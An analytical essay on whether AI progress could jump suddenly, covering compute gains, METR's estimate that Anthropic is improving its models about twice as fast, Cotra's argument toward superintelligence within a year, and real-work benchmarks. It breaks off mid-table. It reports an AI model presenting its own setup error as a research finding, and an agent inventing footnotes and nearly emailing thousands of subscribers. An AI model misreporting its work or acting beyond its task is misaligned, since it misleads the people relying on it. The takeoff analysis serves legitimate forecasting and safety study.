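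The reply is therefore strong for methods that work a little before they work well. It fails if a method is useless below some threshold, as an atomic bomb is below critical mass. People who think AI lacks one crucial ingredient expect such a threshold. Even then, the developer needs access to enough computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies. Others are already using that compute, so a company with a new method would have to buy or rent it from them, or divert chips from serving its own customers.

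The reserve of computing power that developers could add to their largest training runs is probably shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. If both trends continue, the number of such runs that the world's chips could support will halve every year. An idea that would cause a large jump now might cause a smaller one in 2030, because developers would already be using a larger share of the world's computing power.

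### Compute spent on answers

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, but models also use compute each time they answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated both the gain and the compute used per answer for techniques that developers add after the main training run. Most of their estimates of the gain are lower bounds.

| Technique | Gain in training compute | Compute per answer |
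|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, math and dates | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best | over 26 on a math benchmark | 200 times |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | unchanged |

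InstructGPT's gain is the largest in the table and equals about three years of progress at *G* = 15, but it applies only to following instructions. Extra training compute usually helps across many tasks, so a gain equivalent to 3,900 times the compute on one task is much less useful than actually having 3,900 times the compute.

Choosing the best of 100 answers greatly increases capability per unit of training compute, but it may reduce capability per unit of total compute if people use the model often. Someone with one important problem to solve can easily pay 200 times the usual price for an answer, but a company with millions of customers usually can't. The technique can therefore suddenly expand what AI can do while hardly changing what most people get from it.

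Reasoning models combine training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. About half of the gain, measured in logarithms, remained when the newer model answered without extended reasoning. At that ratio, a tenfold gain would consist of a factor of about 3 from training and about 3 from longer reasoning. The longer reasoning made answers 10 to 20 times as long. The factor from training alone equals about five months of growth at *G* = 15.

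Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, usually cost less than 1% of the original training in the cases that Davidson and colleagues studied. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. A developer can make such changes quickly, without waiting for a new data center, and can apply them to a model already in use.

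### A surge in spending

Spending can produce the opposite pattern, a jump in time with no jump per unit of compute. If a company uses ordinary methods to train a model with a hundred times as much compute as the trend predicted for that year, the model's effective compute is 1.7 years ahead of the trend at *G* = 15. But the model is exactly as capable as the old relation predicts for that much compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1.

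In Ho and colleagues' simplified history, something like this happened around 2018 and 2019, when the compute used to train language models rose sharply and then returned to its earlier rate of growth. Anyone who tracked performance only by date would have seen progress speed up, but the change would have been less surprising on a plot of performance against compute.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute also explains most of the progress of the best models since then. From late 2022 to early 2025, the training compute of the top models in their data rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while efficiency gains shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, was somewhat inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, but it achieved a record score because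 OpenAI had trained it with so much compute.

Later the same year, GPT-5 set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on further training of a smaller model. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have predicted a decline in capability.

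## Jumps in calendar time

People who worry about a sudden takeoff often care less about test scores than about how long governments and researchers would have between the first clear warning and AI that nobody can control. Some definitions of takeoff therefore set a length of time, and others compare the rate of progress with an earlier period's. AI progress can meet either kind of definition without a discontinuous jump.

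### How long the transition lasts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to go from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The length matters because people could build new institutions over decades, but over a few days they could only rely on preparations they had already made.

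A fast takeoff can follow a trend exactly. Suppose an AI's ability takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The first 25 doublings take 29.9 months, and the next ten take about three days. If AI reaches human level at the 25th doubling and superintelligence at the 35th, this is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the week it would happen. A slow takeoff can also contain a huge jump, for example if AI covered half the distance to superintelligence overnight and then needed forty years for the rest.

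Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* mostly measures how long it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. Someone who earned $100,000 that year and spent a quarter of their working time proofreading adds $25,000 to the weight of proofreading. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the workers.

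If that share rises by 2 percentage points a month, it goes from 20% to 100% in 40 months with no jump. If one new model takes it from 20% to 60% and the remaining 40 points take twenty years, the takeoff is much longer but begins with a large jump. Nobody can check the record for such a jump yet because, as Davidson says, there is no straightforward way to measure the share.

Davidson's definition covers what AI could do, which may differ from what people use it for. Developers could build a system in months, and regulation could then delay its use for decades. Davidson still thinks the length of the transition matters, because a short one leaves less time to notice warnings and to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

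### How release dates distort the record

Outsiders usually know only when a company released a model, not when it finished building it. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a new model every month, the public record rises smoothly. If it releases nothing for eight months, the public record stays flat and then jumps by eight points, although nothing sudden happened inside the company. Staggered releases can also hide a jump. A company that gains 12 points overnight could release six models over half a year, each two points better than the last, and outsiders would see only a short period of faster progress.

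Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of date can matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd estimated from Anthropic's own version of the ECI that the model represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three if a full release took another month. Using the later date would cut the model's lead over the trend from four months to three.

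Unreleased models can also change the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one step at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that this account no longer fits once the graph includes unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unreleased models' scores, dated each of these models by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. That is also a sensible date for studying feedback, since it is roughly when a model can start helping to build its successor.

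The extra models add less information than the same number of distinct models would. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them have the same dates as public models and are probably different versions of those models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate.

### Anthropic's threshold

A sudden change can also be defined by the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarizes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research,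 rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the speedup. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress can cross this threshold, but a one-time leap followed by a return to the old rate can't. Because the comparison is with the "fastest" earlier rate, a company can't choose a slow period as its baseline. If progress was usually 10 points a year but once stayed at 15 for a long time, the company has to reach 30 points a year, not 20.

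By August 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold. In a public report that month, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the report's private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

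### What METR found

On November 5, 2026, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the study from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

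The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of the table converts each result into the lead over the old trend after one year.

| Analysis | Pace compared with earlier period | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 11 months |
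| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 6 to 22 months |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1 to 23 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 5 months |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores understating its models' abilities, or to other companies tuning their models more closely to benchmarks.

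METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member received and declined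 a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The public numbers are inconclusive, because the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR's staff saw more evidence than anyone else outside Anthropic, which is a good reason to take their judgment seriously. But they reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

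METR's time horizons suggest a smaller speedup across the industry. They were doubling about 1.2 times as fast in November 2026 as in 2025. This rough figure is closer to the estimate that included all developers than to the main estimate.

### A bend with other possible causes

The public scores are also consistent with a jump combined with a change in slope. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which matched the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump without a change in slope. A possible reason for a jump, according to Todd, is that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and may have been about five times as large. A larger training run would make progress arrive sooner, but Anthropic couldn't keep up that rate.

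METR's finding about compute makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't clearly exclude it. As dprkay notes, METR could have meant that compute growth did not speed up over the period as a whole. One large model can still be above the compute trend if the models around it are below the trend.

The blogger nostalgebraist made the main objection to METR's view of the cause in a November 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The best ECI scores in the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly a speedup at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. If each company sped up once, the later speedup could have come from Anthropic adopting the same advance in training methods a year or so after OpenAI. Coding agents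 were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of the first speedup.

This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, because OpenAI's models were already improving quickly in the earlier period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration. But METR's claim is about why progress is still fast in late 2026, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for that.

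Hiring may have helped too. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

If a one-time improvement in training caused most of the speedup, the pace should eventually fall, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted. If automation caused it, each better model should help keep the pace high or raise it further. Scores from the next year would therefore be better evidence about the cause than another analysis of scores from the past year.

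### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

Cotra accepts that AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress and works out how much it must be speeding up researchers. The argument starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If training compute is growing no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from better methods.

Let *c* be the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute and *a* the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency. The old pace is *c* + *a*. If efficiency now improves *k* times as fast, overall progress doubles when

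*c* + *ka* = 2(*c* + *a*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth in compute and tenfold growth in efficiency, which makes *c*/*a* equal to ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.7. Improvements in efficiency would then have to come 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and treats labor and computing power for experiments as about equally important. In that case,

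rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments).

With the same computing power for experiments, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further discovery takes more work. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. A tenfold speedup here means that every researcher gets ten days of work done in each calendar day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

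The last step is that faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further. If this acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

### How firm the tenfold figure is

The result depends heavily on the initial speedup, because the formula squares it. The table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's estimates, using two estimates of how fast efficiency was improving before. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas.

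| Overall speedup | Labor speedup if efficiency grew 10 times a year | Labor speedup if efficiency grew 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1.9 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 18 | 32 |

METR's range across analysis choices is thus compatible with researchers working anywhere from slightly faster than before to more than thirty times as fast. These figures also assume that AI caused the entire speedup. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed in the main estimate, the labor speedup in the middle column would be about 5 instead of 6.4.

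The equal weights for labor and computing power also affect the result, though less. For a doubling of overall progress, the middle column's assumptions give a labor speedup of 7.3. Changing labor's exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise that to about 12, and changing it to 0.6 would lower it to about 5. The argument also requires equal steps on the AECI to represent equal multiples of effective compute. If the newer tests exaggerate gains, as critics suspect of the ECI, the labor speedup is smaller.

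Cotra notes that the answer of 10 is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at about 12. These reports are weak support, since METR (2026) had criticized one of the company's earlier staff surveys for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merged per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

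Estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. According to Todd, researchers at Anthropic estimated in spring that the speedup from Mythos Preview was about 4 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure at about 1.6, which Todd calculated would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's formulas give nearly the same overall rate for that speedup, so Cotra and Todd disagree about the size of the speedup rather than the method. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either AI became far more helpful within months, or part of the measured acceleration has another cause.

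A labor speedup of several times is therefore plausible at Anthropic, but tenfold is an upper-middle estimate under one set of assumptions. The tenfold estimate should not count as a second, independent finding that AI has transformed the company's research.

### Whether the loop produces a jump

Even if the tenfold figure is right, the prediction of superintelligence within a year also depends on assumptions about how quickly further progress raises the pace and how many years superintelligence would take at the old rate.

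Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. The table shows how many old-pace years of progress would follow under three different assumptions.

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| It rises by 1 for each old-pace year gained | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| It doubles for every two old-pace years gained | 1.2 | 3.4 | 11.6 |

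With a constant pace, the trend bends once and progress is then steady. In the second row, progress grows exponentially. In the third, it goes to infinity shortly after the 17th month. No real process can do this, so something would have to slow it first. The last two rows are almost identical for a year, so even a good record of 2027 might not show which of them AI was following.

In the last two cases, superintelligence would arrive within a year only if it were no more than about 3.4 years away at the old pace. If it were ten years away at the old pace, even the third case would take more than sixteen months. Stronger feedback could bring it sooner, but METR's main result is a steeper but constant slope since October 2025. dprkay suspects that the speedup was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would be better evidence of compounding, but the data are too noisy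 to tell.

The loop could weaken because a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and because training each new generation of AI can take months. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that more efficient methods could shorten both experiments and training, so progress might keep accelerating. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that software improvements may become harder to find, but concludes that none of the bottlenecks is decisive.

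*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Money may become a limit too. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, the company's researchers who used AI most were each using $7,500 worth a day in August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, it can't double many more times.

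Companies could also choose to slow down, though an extrapolation assumes that none will. In September, during METR's study, Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

None of the three curves in the table contains a jump, because a feedback loop by itself makes a curve steeper without making it discontinuous. Steep progress can still look like a jump to people who see only finished models. If a company following the third curve released models in months 15 and 17, the second would be ahead of the first by almost six years of progress at the old pace. Long training runs would make the gaps between models larger, since one model could include several months of improvements in methods. A real jump above the steepening curve would require something besides the feedback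 loop, such as a much larger training budget or a method that fails until it passes some threshold and then works well.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives another reason to expect gradual change in AI research. Companies already try as hard as they can to automate it, so they will probably use each improvement as soon as it works, leaving few easy gains to arrive all at once. They have put much less effort into automating most other jobs, so AI might improve at those jobs more suddenly once companies turn to them.

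## Jumps in success at real-world tasks

A company that wants to hand work to AI needs to know how often the result will be good enough to use. The relevant measure is the share of tasks that arise in real work, such as making a chart or a floor plan, that AI completes to a standard the client or employer accepts. Either this share or benchmark scores could jump without a jump in the other.

### What checkable tests leave out

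Benchmark designers usually want a computer to grade the answers, so they state the goal exactly and supply everything a model needs to reach it. The 27-hour time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported also come from tasks with checkable answers.

At work, the goal is often unclear. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe asking Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many earlier graphics as examples. The model put so much information in its chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. People can easily see which chart is better, but it is hard to write a rule that a computer could use to judge them.

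Workers also rely on context that nobody has written down. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. Ho gave the model about forty comments over two rounds, but it still made so many small errors that Ho preferred to start from scratch. One problem was that the model had too little information about Ho's preferences.

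Mistakes in real work can do far more harm than mistakes on a benchmark. Ho also asked an AI agent to copy an article into Epoch's newsletter software. The agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Some benchmarks now penalize dangerous mistakes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's version of AutomationBench gives no credit for a task if the model violates a guardrail while doing it.

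### How a small gain can flip a decision

Suppose a successful job is worth 100 to an employer and a failed one costs 400. If AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected value of using it is

100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400.

The employer breaks even at *p* = 80%, loses an average of 10 per job at 78%, and gains an average of 10 at 82%. That rise of four percentage points would barely show on a graph of success rates, but it turns the use of AI from a loss into a profit.

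In general, if success is worth *G* and failure costs *L*, using AI pays when its reliability is above *L* / (*G* + *L*).

| Cost of a failure, if a success is worth 100 | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 80% |
| 1,900 | 95% |
| 9,900 | 99% |

Costs differ between jobs, so employers cross their thresholds at different times. AI use across an economy can therefore grow gradually even if each employer switches suddenly. It would jump only if many jobs had similar thresholds, or if one model improved enough to cross many of them at once.

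Checking the work also makes the threshold less sharp. Suppose a reviewer can catch every failure before it does harm, at a cost of 20 per job. The expected value is then 100*p* − 20, so using AI is profitable above 20% reliability, and the employer does better without the reviewer only above 95%. In this case, 80% is no longer a threshold. But checking is cheap only for some kinds of work, and a reviewer who has to redo the whole analysis to find the mistake saves the employer nothing.

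### How a large gain can change nothing

A job may require several skills, and the weakest one limits how often AI can finish it. Suppose an architect's client wants an attractive design and an accurate 3D model. An AI gets the design right 60% of the time and the 3D model right 2% of the time. If the two are independent, it completes 1.2% of such jobs. A breakthrough that raises its success at design to 99% would increase the share of jobs it completes to only about 2%.

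The breakthrough may still matter later. If a further advance raised success at 3D modeling from 2% to 90%, the AI would complete 89% of the jobs, compared with the 54% it would have completed without the earlier improvement in its design skills. The jump would come with the second advance, but the first would have made it larger.

Something close to the first stage of this example has happened. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign project for which GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

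AI models are often weak at using ordinary software through the screen. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, though they were growing about as fast. A model that could handle five-hour programming tasks might therefore manage on-screen tasks of only a few minutes.

AI can also be limited by the parts of a job that happen away from the computer. One of the economists at Justified Posteriors calls this the "meeting problem": AI may write the report or the presentation, but much of office work is coordinating with other people. The limit can also change as AI improves. Ho expects that if AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the hard part will become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who equate an occupation with its most visible task will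 therefore expect AI to take over the occupation sooner than it will.

### Epoch's trials on its own work

AI failed all three jobs in Ho's February 2026 trial. Besides the article and the copying, Ho asked for a working replica of Epoch's interactive economic model. Claude Code built a functioning website, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5% for the article and 10% for each of the other two jobs. The dates by which Ho gave AI a 50% chance of success ranged from late 2027 to early 2029.

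In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger trial with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Epoch gave each model roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on all 11 tasks if a person had submitted it, so none of them counts as a finished job.

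The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have left an employer who trusted the report worse off than one who had no report.

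AI did reach the threshold on one task, basic chart-making. Epoch removed it from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is what we would expect from the threshold calculation. It also shows a problem with using such trials to look for jumps. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the share of completed tasks can stay at zero indefinitely.

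Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including these two, met the employee standard. The two had the highest scores yet on the ECI, a broad index of benchmarks, but they did not reach a new level of success at Epoch's work.

### GDPval: expert level on single tasks

Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests them on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts based each task on real work, and graders compare the AI's work with a human expert's. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts shortly after the benchmark's release and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

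Reaching parity was not a surprise. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* had predicted that the next generation of models would beat experts on average if the pattern of improvement between earlier models continued. It also noted that AI lost mostly because it formatted its work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and that models were improving quickly at both.

GDPval's results differ from those of Epoch's trials partly because its tasks are self-contained. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that they miss what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. OpenAI itself said that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone can write down.

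An average can also hide expensive failures. According to Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the AI's losses on GDPval involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Suppose a model is level with the experts, losing half of its comparisons with them, so about 1.35% of its tasks end in a catastrophic error. If each of its other comparisons is worth $100 and ordinary losses cost nothing, the model earns an average of $50 per task. Catastrophic errors that cost more than about $3,700 each would wipe out that gain.

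### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is closer to the work clients actually order. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it to test whether progress on research benchmarks translates into economic value. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI's success rate is the share of projects on which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

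The table converts the published rates into numbers of projects.

| AI agent | Rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first reports gave Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far above any other model's.

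The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% is too large to be luck, but it reflects both better models and a better setup. The score for Opus 4.6 came from an older harness. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent also criticized each piece of work and sent it back for revision, which the center found especially useful.

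The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in the newer setup, and the rate still nearly doubled. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for Opus 4.8, but it cost more per word, so the larger budget did not cover three times as much work.

Automated grading would have made the rise look even more sudden, showing an almost sixfold increase when success had only about doubled. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then produced success rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, two to three times the human figures. It ranked the models well but overrated the new ones.

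The RLI also can't be converted into time horizons, because models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Doubling the length of programming tasks that AI can complete therefore doesn't imply any particular gain on freelance projects.

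### Whether any series shows a jump

The best candidate for a discontinuous jump is on the RLI, but the index's record can settle little because the usual calculation gives very different answers depending on the trend assumed. The best result was 6 projects at launch, 10 when Opus 4.6 came out about four months later, and 38 when Fable 5 came out about four months after that. A straight line through the first two results predicts 14 for the third, which puts Fable 5 about two years ahead of trend. An exponential predicts about 17, which puts it about six months ahead.

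Both answers depend on a handful of projects. If the first two results had been 5 and 12, as could easily have happened by chance, the exponential would have predicted 29 and Fable 5 would have been little more than a month ahead. The early evidence for progress by individual developers was even thinner. The Washington Post (2026) quotes Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's creators, as seeing a trend when Google's score rose from 0.8% to 1.3% with its newest model, a difference of one project.

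A larger body of evidence points to gradual improvement. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) contrasted "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more steadily at many. They took text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked people who do those jobs to rate the AI's answers. They first found little sign of crashing waves in more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. By August, MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reported the same finding from over 60,000 ratings of more than 6,000 tasks.

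This is good evidence about written answers to clearly described tasks, but weaker evidence about whole jobs. Even if AI mastered each task suddenly, the average would rise smoothly if it mastered different tasks at different times. The standard was also low. MIT Sloan says AI can complete 50% to 75% of the tasks without edits, but Bove (2026) stresses in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that most of the work was only "minimally sufficient". An employer who wants better work might still see a sudden change later.

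Other tests are too new to have a trend. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, on which agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in July. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of especially valuable work in November, on which the top score was 12%. Epoch AI's two larger trials were only a month apart. Epoch has also proposed rating, from 0 to 5, how far AI automates each of more than sixty AI research tasks. Repeated ratings could become a useful series, but so far there is only a first version.

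No series of real-work results establishes a jump, and only the RLI and the MIT ratings have much of a record in which to look for one. Rerunning older models in the newest RLI setup would help most, since it would separate progress in the models from progress in the software around them.

### Small trials and interested graders

Critics can object that these trials are small and that the graders have a stake in the result. Epoch's staff judged whether AI could do their own work. OpenAI sells the kind of models that GDPval tests. Mercor, whose *APEX Benchmarks* gives a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, supplies experts to AI developers. Epoch AI reviewed the RLI, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created, and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

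Human experts grading GDPval agreed about which of two work products was better only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors. A change of a few points in the score could therefore come from a change of graders.

Work without an answer key needs a human judge, and the natural choice is the person who would have to use the result. An outsider might have accepted GPT-6 Astra's report without noticing that its main finding was a setup error. Outsiders can still check many of the failures, such as invented footnotes and empty answers, because these are not matters of taste. For more subjective judgments, employers could mix AI work with human work and not tell the graders which is which.

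A trial as small as Epoch's can miss a modest improvement, but it would probably catch a sudden jump to completing nearly half of the jobs, provided the jobs are typical and the standard for success stays the same. If AI could complete 16% of jobs like Epoch's, a trial of 11 would still have no successes about 15% of the time, so Epoch's result doesn't conflict with the RLI. If AI could complete 40% of them, the chance of no successes would be less than 1%.

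## Jumps in economic output: the GDP-doubling test

Once AI can do enough paid work well enough, the world economy should start to grow faster. Paul Christiano's test from February 2018 uses this growth to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano thought output was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

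### From doubling times to growth rates

An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of

2^(1/*n*) − 1

a year. That is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano expected the same ratio at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling (9% a year) coming before a two-year doubling (41% a year). World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

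The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. An economy that doubles during 2035 has usually also doubled over the four years from 2032 to 2035, so if the intervals could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as slow.

The table shows two paths that both end with a one-year doubling.

| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Output after year 4 (start = 100) | Takeoff |
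|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 100% | 209 | Slow |
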